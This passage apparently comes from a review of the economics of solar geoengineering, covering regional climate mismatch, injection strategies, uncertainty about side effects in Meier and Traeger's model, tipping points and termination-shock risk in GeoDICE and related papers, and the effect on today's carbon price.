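In these studies, the angle varies widely between aspects of the climate. One high-resolution model with a dimmed Sun gave about 6° for both average and extreme temperature, 23° for extreme rainfall and 25° for rainfall minus evaporation, which determines how much water is available. A second model, with simulated sulphate injections, gave 6° for average temperature, 13° for extreme temperature, 15° for extreme rainfall and 30° for rainfall minus evaporation. Belaia and colleagues used the worst of these, 30°, as their main case, although they think an angle below 10° is defensible because most evidence on economic damage concerns temperature.

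Much of the spread therefore comes from different judgments about which hazard matters, rather than disagreement about physics. The angle depends on that judgment even within a single model. Better climate models would not settle it, because economists would have to estimate how much harm a lost unit of rainfall does compared with a degree of warming.

*A multi-model assessment of regional climate disparities caused by solar geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2014) compared 12 climate models across 22 regions after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, with the Sun dimmed to compensate. In every model, all regions moved closer to their pre-industrial temperature as dimming increased, up to at least 85% of the amount that restored the global average. But in 11 of the 12 models, any dimming at all moved at least one region further from its pre-industrial rainfall. The models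 disagreed about which regions these were, and no region showed harm in all 12.

Belaia and colleagues converted these results into angles of 18–32° for temperature, with a median of 24.5°. They treated the largest dose that harms no region as the dose that minimizes total damage. This overstates the angle, because the region that is easiest to overcool limits the harmless dose. In the example with the tropics and the high latitudes, the tropics begin to lose at half the full dose, so the same conversion would give 60° instead of the true 37°. For rainfall, where the harmless dose is usually zero, they used the average of the regions' best doses and got 53°. With the formula above, that angle would lower the best share to 54%.

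Kravitz and colleagues also combined temperature and rainfall by measuring each change against normal year-to-year variation. With equal weights, the largest dose that harmed no region had a median of 91%. This result mostly reflects temperature, because the temperature changes were about ten times as large as the rainfall changes by this measure. Summer and winter averages gave similar results to annual ones, which partly addresses the worry about seasons, though a seasonal average can still hide a late monsoon.

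The angle that represents how well the cooling matches greenhouse warming is a fixed number, but the match may change over time. Ricke (2011) found in *Characterizing Impacts and Implications of Proposals for Solar Radiation Management* that the mismatch generally grows the longer the cooling offsets rising greenhouse gases. The mismatch also grows with climate sensitivity, so an economic model that draws the angle and climate sensitivity independently understates the chance of high warming and poor cooling occurring together.

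### Choosing where to inject

Most of the simulations behind these beliefs dim the Sun or spread the haze evenly, but a real programme could choose the latitudes where it injects. Injecting only at the equator is the main thing to avoid, because it leaves the tropics too cold and the poles too warm, as in the example. *Identifying climate impacts from different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* used a British climate model to compare equatorial and multi-latitude injection, each cooling the planet by about 3 °C, and found this pattern in the equatorial case.

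*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) compares five strategies in one American climate model. All start in 2035 and bring warming back to 1 °C above the pre-industrial level. One injects at the equator, three inject at matching latitudes north and south (15°, 30° or 60°), and one adjusts injections at several latitudes to control the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles.

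Petchetti and Visioni then trained a statistical classifier to identify the strategy from a year's temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It became reliable only 8 to 14 years after deployment began, and its best accuracy was 87%, compared with 20% for guessing. No single regional measurement gave more than 60% accuracy. The equatorial and 60° strategies were the easiest to recognize. This suggests that the sensible strategies differ little compared with natural variability, and that most of the gain comes from avoiding the extremes. However, the test used only three simulations of each strategy, and its annual averages could miss important local differences.

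Equal injections at 30° north and south roughly preserve the temperature balance between the hemispheres in two climate models, according to Reflective's *Meridional Temperature Gradients*. Operators could also adjust the split as they observed the results. But although injecting in the north helps to sustain the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, it also increases the risk of Antarctic melting, while injecting in the south reduces that risk. Reflective adds that the balance depends mostly on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and much less on how the haze behaves. Better knowledge of the droplets would therefore do little to reduce uncertainty about the balance.

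A better match need not reduce efficiency much. Spreading 10 million tonnes of sulphur between 30° south and 30° north instead of releasing it at the equator reduced the forcing by 11% in Niemeier and Timmreck's model and did not change it in Kleinschmitt and colleagues' model. The models differ more on the effect of injection height. Injecting at 24 km instead of 19 km increased the forcing by half in Niemeier and Timmreck's model, but varying the height from 17 to 23 km made almost no difference in Kleinschmitt and colleagues' model.

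Releasing sulphuric acid droplets already close to the best size for scattering light, instead of sulphur dioxide, could also make the cooling more efficient. Weisenstein and colleagues simulated this and found that each tonne of sulphur reduced forcing more in all three of their models, so the same cooling would need less sulphur and cause less of the harm that grows with tonnage. They assumed the droplet size instead of simulating the trail behind the aircraft, and producing such droplets in flight would be harder than releasing sulphur dioxide.

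## Uncertainty about side effects

Even a planner who knew exactly how much each tonne of sulphur would cool the planet would have to guess how much harm it would do. The possible harms Meier and Traeger name are changes in rainfall, acid rain, a thinner ozone layer, and lower crop yields from altered sunlight. Injections could also affect the air people breathe. According to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, scientists understand the effect on global temperature reasonably well but are uncertain about the effects on physical systems.

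### Harms in tonnes, lives and dollars

Acid rain is probably a minor problem at moderate doses. Meier and Traeger cite an estimate that fuel burning and industry emit about 136 million tonnes of sulphur a year. The 5 million tonnes they consider for 2050 would add less than 4% to that.

The droplets that fall to the ground also add to fine-particle pollution. Reflective's *Surface Air Quality* cites an estimate that 1 °C of cooling would add about as much sulphur pollution as the world's aircraft do. Changes in weather and in ozone near the ground matter more, and researchers disagree about their net effect. Reflective reports 2% more deaths from fine particles and ozone at 0.5 °C of cooling. Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026) held warming at 1.5 °C in three sets of climate-model runs and found 0.4% fewer such deaths, though the results ranged from a decrease to an increase. Their model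 left out some of the chemistry, including how the haze affects the light that drives ozone reactions. The changes they found were smaller than the improvements they expect from air-quality policies over the same period.

Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, compared the deaths that injections would cause, through air pollution and extra ultraviolet light, with the deaths that cooling would prevent. At their central estimates, cooling prevents 13 times as many deaths as the injections cause. They estimate that over 400,000 lives would be saved a year, but their 90% range runs from 1.2 million more deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the effects of temperature, so better knowledge of ozone or air pollution would not narrow it much. Deaths fall in hot, poor regions and rise in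 cool, rich ones.

Changes in light are harder to value. The haze reduces direct sunlight and increases scattered light. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) notes that only a few studies have examined how this would affect solar panels.

Few researchers have estimated the total harm from side effects in dollars. *The social costs of solar radiation management* (Bronsther and Xu, 2025) puts it at between $0 and $809 billion a year. Meier and Traeger's best guess, 0.1% of world output per million tonnes of sulphur, comes to about $675 billion a year for 5 million tonnes, which is towards the top of that range. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may assume different doses.

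The death estimates allow a rough check on Meier and Traeger's best guess. If the injections prevent 400,000 deaths a year, 13 times as many as they cause, they cause about 30,000. At $3 million a life, an arbitrary but middling value, that is a loss of $90 billion a year, or 0.07% of world output, for about 1 °C of cooling. Their guess for a similar dose is 0.5%, which leaves a wide margin for harms that nobody has counted, though no evidence shows that the margin is the right size.

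### Slow and quick uncertainty

Meier and Traeger's *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences* starts from this best guess and adds two kinds of uncertainty to its model, which runs in ten-year steps.

Slow uncertainty never fully resolves. The harm in any decade is the expected harm $dI$, where $I$ is the injection rate in million tonnes of sulphur a year, plus a surprise $\pi$ that changes from one decade to the next:

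$$\pi_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t\sqrt{I_t} + 0.75\,\pi_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01% of output. Three-quarters of a bad surprise carries over into the next decade, so the planner learns something from it, but new shocks keep arriving. Meier and Traeger treat the strength of the cooling in the same way.

Quick uncertainty resolves during the first decade of injections. The harm per tonne and the cooling strength are fixed, and the planner learns their true values by the end of that decade. The harm follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.1% of output per million tonnes and a standard deviation of 0.05%. This distribution can't go below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. The cooling strength $f_3$ has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which Meier and Traeger chose to be a little wider than the disagreement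 among climate models. They expect the uncertainty about cooling to resolve quickly, but they are less sure about the harm, since some effects may accumulate slowly.

With these numbers, the slow uncertainty is much smaller than the quick uncertainty. At 5 million tonnes a year, the expected harm is 0.5% of output. One standard deviation of quick uncertainty is 0.25%, while a typical slow shock is 0.02%, or 0.09% when its effects are summed over all later decades. Meier and Traeger's own values don't support their claim that the slow uncertainty will be larger at a few million tonnes.

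### Risk aversion

In the one-line model, a planner who cares only about average output has no reason to respond to the spread of possible side-effect damage. Meier and Traeger's planner also dislikes risk, so would accept somewhat lower average output for more certainty.

Many climate-economy models use one number both for this dislike of risk and for the dislike of unequal consumption over time. Raising it to a realistic level of risk aversion would also make the planner discount the losses of richer future generations much more heavily. Meier and Traeger separate the two attitudes, using a method that Traeger had applied to the optimal carbon tax. Welfare from decade $t$ onwards is

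$$V_t = \log C_t + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\log E\left[\exp(\alpha V_{t+1})\right],$$

where $C_t$ is consumption, $\beta$ is the discount factor for a decade (0.87) and $\alpha$ sets the attitude to risk. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the second term becomes the ordinary discounted average of future welfare. When $\alpha$ is negative, bad outcomes count for more than good ones of the same size. Meier and Traeger set it to −1, which matches how investors behave in financial markets and corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 8. A person with that coefficient would give up roughly 4% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%.

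The welfare loss from a risk grows with the square of the risk's size. If future welfare is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its mean, the planner would give up 0.005 to remove the risk. If the gap is 0.01, the planner would give up only 0.00005, a hundredth as much. The uncertain part of the side-effect damage is a fraction of 1% of output, so this uncertainty matters little.

### Why every uncertainty term lowers injections

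With slow uncertainty, the best injection is still proportional to the carbon dioxide concentration $m$, measured relative to its pre-industrial level. The earlier formula gains one new term above the line and one below it:

$$I^* = \left(\frac{(1-n)\gamma f_3 - X}{d+\gamma f_2 + Y}\right)^{1/n} m,$$

$$X = \frac{-\alpha\beta(1-n)\gamma^2}{2(1-\beta\kappa)}\cdot\frac{\sigma_n^2+2\rho\sigma_n\sigma_c+\sigma_c^2}{(1-\beta\Gamma)^2}, \qquad Y = \frac{-\alpha\beta}{2(1-\beta\kappa)}\cdot\frac{\sigma_d^2+\gamma^2\sigma_l^2}{(1-\beta\Gamma)^2}.$$

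The new symbols are:

- $\sigma_d$, the size of the shocks to side-effect damage;
- $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_n$, the shocks to cooling, one for the part that scales with tonnage and one for the part that weakens as the dose rises;
- $\sigma_c$, the shocks to the interaction between carbon dioxide and sulphur, and $\rho$, their correlation with $\sigma_n$, which Meier and Traeger set to 0.5;
- $\Gamma$, the fraction of a shock that carries over, 0.75 in every case;
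- $\kappa$, the share of output that comes from capital. It appears because a loss of output today also reduces investment, and so future output.

Since $\alpha$ is negative, $X$ and $Y$ can't be negative. $X$ reduces the value of the cooling and $Y$ adds to the cost of the sulphur, so both lower the injection. $X$ is zero only if the two shocks in it are equally large and always offset each other. With these values, persistence multiplies each variance by about eight, because a planner who cares about the future dislikes shocks that last.

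These uncertainties lower injections because the variance of each of these shocks grows with the amount of sulphur, so a planner who injects nothing avoids them all. Uncertainty about the climate's response to carbon dioxide alone is different, because it depends on the carbon dioxide concentration and is added to the forcing. Injections neither raise nor lower that risk, so it drops out of the formula. Meier and Traeger included it because it might make solar geoengineering more worthwhile, but it cannot do so in their equations. In the one-line model, a wider range of sensitivities does raise the best share. The finding that every uncertainty lowers injections therefore results partly from omitting this insurance effect.

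With a conventional capital share of 0.3, the slow terms together lower the best injection by less than 0.2%. The part of $Y$ that represents uncertain side effects has the same effect as raising $d$ by 0.005%.

Quick uncertainty about the cooling multiplies the result by a further factor, which Meier and Traeger derive by rounding $n$ from 0.69 to two-thirds:

$$\left(\sqrt{1+Q^2}-Q\right)^3.$$

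$Q$ grows with risk aversion, the variance of the cooling strength, climate damage and the carbon dioxide concentration, so the best injection rises slightly less than in proportion to carbon dioxide. At their parameter values, $Q$ is about 0.0007, which lowers the best injection by another 0.2%. Quick uncertainty about the harm lowers it by about the same amount. Risk aversion could therefore explain the direction of the effect in Heutel and colleagues' journal article, but not a large reduction.

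### Starting in 2050

Meier and Traeger apply the model to their 2050 scenario, in which the world has warmed by 1.8 °C. They use two values for climate damage at 3 °C of warming. They measure the net benefit as the climate damage avoided in the current period minus the harm and cost of the injections.

| Result | Climate damage of 3.2% of output at 3 °C | Climate damage of 6.3% of output at 3 °C |
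|---|---|---|
| Best injection at the start (million tonnes of sulphur a year) | about 5 | about 10 |
| Expected net benefit at the start | 0.19% of output | 0.48% of output |
| Expected net benefit after a decade of learning | 0.28% of output | 0.62% of output |
| Chance of stopping after a decade | 25% | just under 10% |

Uncertainty barely changes the first row. Doubling the standard deviations of the quick uncertainty lowers the injection more, but still only slightly.

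Learning has a much larger effect. When Meier and Traeger made the planner keep the original dose in the second decade, regardless of what the first revealed, the expected net benefit rose only from 0.19% to 0.21%, because of the extra carbon dioxide and warming. Being able to adjust the dose accounts for the remaining gain, from 0.21% to 0.28%. Learning the size of the harm is worth more than learning the cooling strength at the lower level of climate damage, but about the same at the higher level, where the cooling strength matters more.

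The adjustments can be large. By the formula, a planner should inject about 10 million tonnes after learning that the harm per tonne is half the best guess, and about 3 million after learning that it is 1.5 times the best guess. Meier and Traeger's results also give considerable weight to final doses of half and twice the original.

The 25% chance of stopping depends on Meier and Traeger's assumption that governments will continue only if the net benefit in that period exceeds 0.1% of world output, because a smaller gain would not be worth the political opposition. Without this rule, the formula never gives a dose of zero, since the first tonnes cool much more than later ones. A stop in the model therefore means that the gain was too small, not necessarily that the injections did more harm than good. The decision to start depends on the same rule, and governments would not start if the threshold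 were 0.2% of output or if they judged the programme at today's level of warming.

Meier and Traeger conclude that a large trial lasting a decade or so would be reasonable, but that nobody should count on solar geoengineering as a reliable remedy or as the only one. Both conclusions follow from their numbers, though the second depends on a threshold that they chose without evidence about real politics.

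### Are the assumptions stacked against geoengineering?

Meier and Traeger say repeatedly that geoengineering's success in their model is robust because their assumptions are unfavorable to it. They point to moderate climate damage, wide uncertainty with a fat upper tail, and their treatment of learning.

The point about climate damage is convincing. Their lower value is 50% above the one in DICE but well below several recent estimates.

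Meier and Traeger's point about wide uncertainty is weaker, because they widen the range around a fixed best guess. Their 2023 slides describe the best amount to inject as extremely sensitive to that guess, and raising the guess from 0.1% to the 0.21% implied by Heutel and colleagues' assumption would cut the amount by more than half. The gamma distribution gives only a 3% chance that the harm is greater than 0.21%, which is low for a figure that other economists have used as their central assumption. In the high-uncertainty version the chance is about 12%, but keeping the mean at 0.1% also requires a 10% chance that the harm is less than a tenth of the best guess. Someone who thought 0.2% as likely as 0.1% would have a higher mean and would inject much less.

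The harm is also proportional to the amount of sulphur, so it does not accelerate at any dose. Suppose instead that each million tonnes costs 0.1% of output up to some threshold and 0.5% beyond it, perhaps because ozone loss accelerates. If the planner knows the threshold is 5 million tonnes, the best injection stays at 4.8 million. If the threshold is equally likely to be 3 or 7 million, each extra million tonnes above 3 costs 0.3% on average, while its cooling is worth only about 0.15%. The planner then stops at 3 million, more than a third below the original dose, even though the planner is not risk-averse and the average threshold is still 5 million. Uncertainty about where harm accelerates could therefore matter far more than uncertainty about the harm per tonne. Belaia's quadratic damage has no such threshold either.

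The model assumes that the planner discovers the true values after a decade of any deployment, however small. This counts against geoengineering in one respect, because if larger injections revealed more, there would be a reason to start with a higher dose. But the assumption also makes learning easy. Even in simulations where researchers knew all the inputs, Petchetti and Visioni's classifier took 8 to 14 years to tell injection strategies apart. Harm to crops in one region, or a disease that takes decades to develop, could take longer to detect. If the planner learned less in the first decade, the gain from adjusting the dose would be smaller, and some harmful programmes would continue.

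Finally, the distribution covers only the size of the harms that Meier and Traeger considered, and its mean comes from three guesses about them. An unforeseen kind of harm would change the best guess as well as the spread around it, and no amount of risk aversion around the old guess would account for it. Andersson, Hansson and Fridahl (2026), in *Expertise at the Limits of Quantified Risk*, discuss the argument that, under this much uncertainty, public trust in experts has to rest on something other than their skill at quantifying risk. That is a reason to distrust a range as narrow as 0.1% give or take 0.05%, but it does not provide a better estimate. Meier and Traeger do not consider their model a sufficient basis for promoting large-scale experiments.

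## Tipping points and the risk that deployment fails or stops

Climate sensitivity and the severity of side effects each have one true value, and a small change in the assumed value changes the result a little. Tipping points and a halt to injections are instead events whose risks depend partly on the planner's choices. Warming could push part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, past a tipping point, after which the change is irreversible. Governments could choose to stop the injections, or a war or an economic collapse could force them to. More cooling makes tipping less likely, but it also masks more warming, which would return if the injections stopped.

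### GeoDICE

Helwegen and colleagues added both events to GeoDICE, their version of DICE with sulphur injections and with damages divided among temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and sulphur. In the model, tipping is impossible below 2 °C of warming, and above that its yearly probability rises in proportion to the excess. Tipping permanently lowers world output by 10%. A planner who relied on emissions cuts alone and ignored the risk of tipping would face a 50% chance of it within 400 years.

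Solar geoengineering also has a constant chance of about 0.056% a year, or 20% over 400 years, of becoming permanently unusable, for example because it turns out to destroy ozone. In the basic runs, the only harm from such a failure is the loss of the cooling, because Helwegen and colleagues optimistically assume that people would notice the danger and stop in time.

Helwegen and colleagues solved the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end to find the best action in every state the world might reach. The planner knows the odds of either event but not when it will happen, and can change policy once a decade. They then simulated each policy 5,000 times and scored welfare on a scale where doing nothing gets 0 and the best emission cuts get 100 in a world without either event.

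| Policy | Warming without random events | Welfare score without random events | Chance of tipping by 2415 | Social cost of carbon in 2015, with random events ($ per tonne of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | peaks at 3.1 °C | 100 | 37.8% | 41 |
| Solar geoengineering only | 5.4 °C in 2400, still rising | 186 | 61.0% | 23 |
| Both | peaks at 1.6 °C | 238 | 6.2% | 20 |

Solar geoengineering alone can't stabilize the temperature. Without emission cuts, carbon dioxide reaches 2,000 parts per million by 2260, and each extra tonne of sulphur cools less than the one before. The planner eventually accepts more warming rather than inject more sulphur, and the temperature passes 2 °C. When the planner also cuts emissions, the dose peaks at about 35 million tonnes of sulphur a year, equivalent to an estimated three to four Pinatubo eruptions.

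The high score for solar geoengineering alone is largely due to discounting. It keeps the world cooler than emission cuts do for the first two centuries, and its tipping risk is lower until 2350. Later harm adds little to the score because the planner discounts future welfare at 1.5% a year before allowing for economic growth. Helwegen and colleagues tested a lower rate of 0.5%, but only for the policies that include emission cuts.

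### If the technology never works

Helwegen and colleagues also simulated a case in which solar geoengineering has only a 30% chance of becoming available, in 2055. If it becomes available, the chance of failure is 20% in the first decade, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 1% per decade after that. In this case, a failure causes a one-off loss of output that grows with the dose.

The welfare score is 125 with the prospect of solar geoengineering, compared with 105 for emission cuts alone when tipping is possible. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the world does about as well as it would with emission cuts alone, because the technology never arrives in most of these cases. The emission cut in 2015 is 17%, compared with 18% without that prospect. Helwegen and colleagues conclude that governments should keep the option open through research, though their model leaves out the risk that a large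 test does great harm.

In the runs where the technology arrives, the planner starts with a small dose and peaks at 31.4 million tonnes. Without the loss from a sudden stop, the peak would be 34.7 million. In a more extreme scenario, tipping is four times as likely, and the formula implies that a failure at 5 million tonnes a year would destroy half of the world's capital. The planner, who trusts that the chance of failure is 0.056% a year, then waits until warming reaches 2 °C to start, but eventually injects 27.6 million tonnes a year. A failure at that dose would destroy about 85% of capital.

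### What moves the result

The sensitivity tests changed one assumption at a time in the run that uses both instruments.

| Change | Peak injection | Date when emission cuts reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the side-effect damage | 23% lower | 6 years earlier |
| Emission cuts become cheaper faster | 17% lower | about 30 years earlier |
| Discount rate on welfare of 0.5% instead of 1.5% | 11% lower | 23 years earlier |
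| Half the temperature damage, twice the rainfall damage | 7% lower | 4 years later |
| Failure chance of 80% over 400 years instead of 20% | 2% lower | 17 years earlier |
| Tipping possible from 1 °C instead of 2 °C | 2% higher | no change |

Adding tipping points or deployment failure to the model hardly changes the best dose. A planner who can use both solar geoengineering and emissions cuts keeps warming below 2 °C, so tipping can happen only after a failure. Even a threshold of 1 °C adds only a small yearly risk. Failure matters little because it does no direct damage in these runs. Even the higher failure chance is at most 0.4% a year, so the planner expects to use the technology for a long time. The planner also cuts emissions sooner as a precaution. The result therefore depends on failures being rare and fairly harmless.

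### Which tipping points cooling can help with

*Climate tipping points and solar geoengineering* (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh, 2016) compared three rules for each of three types of tipping point: banning solar geoengineering, using it from the start as insurance against tipping, and using it only after tipping. Solar geoengineering helped most with tipping points that make temperature respond more strongly to carbon, and least with those that directly destroy output. Before any tipping, it lowered the temperature but also led to smaller emission cuts and a higher carbon dioxide concentration.

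In the one-line model, the benefit of solar geoengineering depends on the type of tipping. If tipping raises climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 5 °C, the yearly loss rises from 3.0% to 8.3% of output without solar geoengineering, but only from 1.5% to 2.2% if a planner can adjust the dose. If tipping instead destroys 10% of output for good, no dose brings that output back. Cooling can reduce this kind of loss only by making tipping less likely, so a rule that forbids cooling until after tipping gives up its main benefit.

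GeoDICE gives a similar result. In one run, tipping adds warming whenever the temperature is above 1.5 °C, because the Earth's surface reflects less sunlight. The planner accepts a small chance of this, and if it happens, slightly more sulphur suppresses the feedback. If solar geoengineering has already failed, tipping can add more than 2 °C of warming.

Helwegen and colleagues criticize the 2016 paper's method because its planner looks only four steps ahead, which they consider unsuitable for decisions that span centuries. This casts more doubt on the size of the effects the paper estimates than on its ranking of tipping points, which follows from what cooling can undo.

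Some tipping points depend on more than global temperature. Futerman (2025) finds in a review, *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, that cooling could partly reduce the risk for most of those driven mainly by temperature. *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, which uses one American climate model, reports lower risks for many tipping points but not all. In its simulations, injections at low latitudes protected coral reefs and the Amazon rainforest better than the other strategies did. Strategies that adjust injections to preserve the overall temperature pattern were not the most effective for many tipping points.

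### A sudden and permanent stop

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, reach a much less favourable result than GeoDICE. In their model, catastrophe depends on how fast the planet warms as well as how far, and a sudden stop produces very fast warming. Damage as a share of output is

$$D = \alpha_1 T^2 + \omega\,\alpha_2 T^4, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\delta-8)}}.$$

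The first term is ordinary climate damage, about 2.5% of output at 2.5 °C. The second is catastrophic damage, which would reduce output by 25% at 3 °C if it were certain. Its probability, $\omega$, depends on $\delta$, the fastest rate of warming so far divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015 °C a year. The probability is one half when $\delta$ is 8. Because $\delta$ never falls, a few years of rapid warming raise the expected damage for the rest of the century.

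The programme stops for good with the same probability $p$ each year. The chance that it survives $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$, so a yearly chance of 0.1% means a 10% chance of a stop within a century, 0.5% means 39% and 1% means 63%. Estrada and colleagues calculate the total discounted damage for a stop in each possible year and weight each total by its probability:

$$E[PV] = \sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p)^{t-1}p\,PV_t + (1-p)^n PV_{\text{no stop}}.$$

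Injections start in 2020 and hold warming to an intermediate path regardless of emissions. The later emission cuts begin, the more warming the injections must offset.

| Start of emission cuts | Warming hidden by 2100 | When solar geoengineering reduces expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.39 °C | in most cases, unless the hidden warming returns in under 5 years |
| 2040 | 1.05 °C | mostly if the return takes at least 8–10 years |
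| 2050 | 1.6 °C | mostly if the return takes more than 13 years |
| Never | 2.13 °C | if the yearly chance of a stop is below about 0.5%, or up to 4.5% if the return takes 20 years |

The damage function explains much of this pattern. If 0.39 °C returns over five years, it adds warming at about five times the safe rate, and the chance of catastrophe from that alone is below 1%. If it returns over three years, the rate is nearly nine times the safe one and the chance is about 80%. If 2.13 °C returns over five years, the rate is 28 times the safe one and catastrophe is practically certain.

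Without emission cuts, expected damage is highest when the yearly chance of a stop is about 3%, within a tested range of 0–10%. At 10%, the programme usually ends within a decade or so, while it is masking only a few tenths of a degree of warming. At 3%, it lasts about 33 years on average, so it usually ends before the end of the century, by which time it is masking a lot of warming.

Estrada and colleagues call parts of their calibration speculative. For the case without emission cuts, they chose a very high emissions path because it allows catastrophe with or without solar geoengineering, not because they think it likely. If hidden warming takes 15 years to return, larger catastrophic losses strengthen the case for solar geoengineering over doing nothing, because uncontrolled warming could also cause a catastrophe.

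### The same yearly chance with a different result

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, also assume a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent stop, yet find that solar geoengineering raises welfare. In their model, a vulnerable country, or a coalition that acts first, starts injections when warming reaches 2 °C and then prevents any further rise. If the programme stops at a carbon dioxide concentration of 800 parts per million, the stop permanently reduces the economy's productivity by 12.5%, in addition to the damage from renewed warming.

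The two papers differ in the size of the loss and in how much warming injections are masking when they stop. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, warming at 800 parts per million would be about 3.5 °C without injections, which mask 1.5 °C of it. Estrada and colleagues' catastrophic term would cost about 45% of output at 3.5 °C if fully triggered. Hartzmark and Shue's planner also taxes carbon at its full social cost, and cheap clean energy or cheap carbon removal often arrives before deployment begins. Their result reverses when a stop is very likely and losses are large at moderate carbon dioxide concentrations.

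They acknowledge that if governments end a programme because it does serious harm, it would probably have done harm while it was running too, and that their model leaves this harm out.

### Why beliefs about politics matter

Adding a stop to the one-line model allows a direct comparison between political and physical uncertainty. Suppose that the dose and the greenhouse forcing stay constant, that a stop happens with probability $p$ a year, and that it permanently destroys a share $kG^2$ of output. If the planner discounts future losses at a rate $r$, the best share is

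$$\frac{G}{R} = \frac{as^2}{as^2 + b + \dfrac{p}{r}\,k}.$$

The risk of a stop therefore acts like extra side-effect damage. The warming after a stop reaches the same level whatever the earlier dose was, so it drops out of the formula. The table uses a discount rate of 2%, Hartzmark and Shue's loss of 12.5% for 1.5 °C of hidden warming, and the assumption that the loss grows with the square of the hidden warming.

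| Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Best share at a sensitivity of 3 °C | Best share at a sensitivity of 5 °C | Average saving at 3 °C (share of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 74% | 1.5% |
| 0.056%, as in GeoDICE | 37% | 48% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 7% | 7% | 0.1% |

Raising the yearly chance of a stop from GeoDICE's value to 0.5% cuts the best share by two-thirds, a larger change than raising climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 5 °C produces. At 0.5%, sensitivity hardly affects the best share, because a more sensitive climate makes each unit of cooling more valuable but also makes the warming that returns after a stop more harmful. Much of the value of solar geoengineering as insurance against high sensitivity therefore depends on confidence that deployment will last. This calculation is less favourable to deployment than Hartzmark and Shue's because the programme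 never shrinks, so the risk of a stop never ends.

Models built for greenhouse gases can mostly ignore short political shocks, because the climate responds over decades and the shocks average out. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues, in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, point out that even the COVID-19 pandemic barely affected the global climate. Injections act within about a year, so a broken treaty can quickly change temperatures. Voters might also blame the programme for a drought that would have happened anyway, and natural variability would make that hard to disprove.

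### Restarting before the warming returns

All these calculations assume that a stop is permanent. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that it usually would not be, and that a dangerous rebound requires a large amount of offset warming, a sudden stop and a long interruption. It suggests that a programme offsetting up to about 0.4 °C could end overnight without adding more than 0.2 °C of warming per decade. Estrada and colleagues also find that small doses are safest. With 0.3 °C of cooling, solar geoengineering increased expected damage in 10–26% of the combinations of stopping probability and return time that they tested, compared with 59–96% for 2 °C of cooling.

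For larger programmes, Parker and Irvine's argument relies on the delay before warming returns. About 92% of the haze would remain a month after the last injection, and it would take more than eight months to fall by half. The oceans would slow the warming further. Operators would therefore have at least several months to repair the system or bring in backup aircraft, and any country with the means could do this work.

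A lack of money would rarely prevent a restart. Even if the programme cost $50 billion in the first year, more than most estimates, it would take more than 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies only if world output fell by over 90%. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. A global nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could still disable every operator at once, and rapid warming would then add to the disaster.

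Politicians could also choose to stop solar geoengineering. This would cause a rebound in warming only if they ended it suddenly rather than gradually and prevented every other capable country from continuing. Parker and Irvine's cautious phase-out pace is 0.2 °C per decade, or 50 years for each degree of warming that geoengineering hides. At that pace, a phase-out would take 100 years when 2 °C is hidden, so the 20-year return in Estrada and colleagues' analysis is very fast. Meier and Traeger calculate a 25% chance of stopping, but this is less alarming because the decision comes after only a decade, when an orderly phase-out would be easier.

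In the one-line model, being able to restart reduces the chance of a permanent stop. If operators recovered from nine interruptions in ten, a yearly chance of 0.5% would become 0.05%, and the best share would rise from 12% to 38%. Nobody has good evidence for the chance of an interruption or the recovery rate. Parker and Irvine expect countries to protect such a system much as they protect power plants and airports, but concede that precautions sometimes fall short, as they did before the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Wide access to the technology also has a drawback, because if no single country could stop the injections, people harmed by them might be unable to stop them either.

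Estrada and colleagues reply that solar geoengineering becomes attractive only when cooperation on emissions has failed, so a world that needs it is unlikely to run it reliably. They infer that a world able to run it safely would probably have solved the emissions problem and would not need it. Their own results don't support the claim that such a world would not need it. When emission cuts start in 2030 and any shutdown of solar geoengineering takes 15 years, adding it still saves $77–122 trillion in present value compared with the cuts alone.

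The first claim is stronger, but countries' failure to cut emissions is an imperfect guide to whether they would resume injections. Cutting emissions requires most large economies to bear a cost, while resuming injections requires one capable country to pay about $12.5 billion a year and the others to let it. A rival could still ground the aircraft in a dispute over who sets the temperature, and backup aircraft would not resolve that dispute.

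## Effects on emission cuts today

Solar geoengineering lowers the social cost of carbon, and can do so decades before anyone uses it. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet when governments might be able to cool it cheaply, so the prospect of geoengineering lowers the optimal level of emission cuts now.

### Why the carbon price falls, but not to zero

In the one-line model, the loss from unchecked warming is $as^2R^2$. The best dose of geoengineering reduces this loss to $as^2R^2(1-g)$, where $g$ is the share offset at that dose. It therefore also reduces the harm from an extra unit of greenhouse forcing by the fraction $g$, which is half at the central values.

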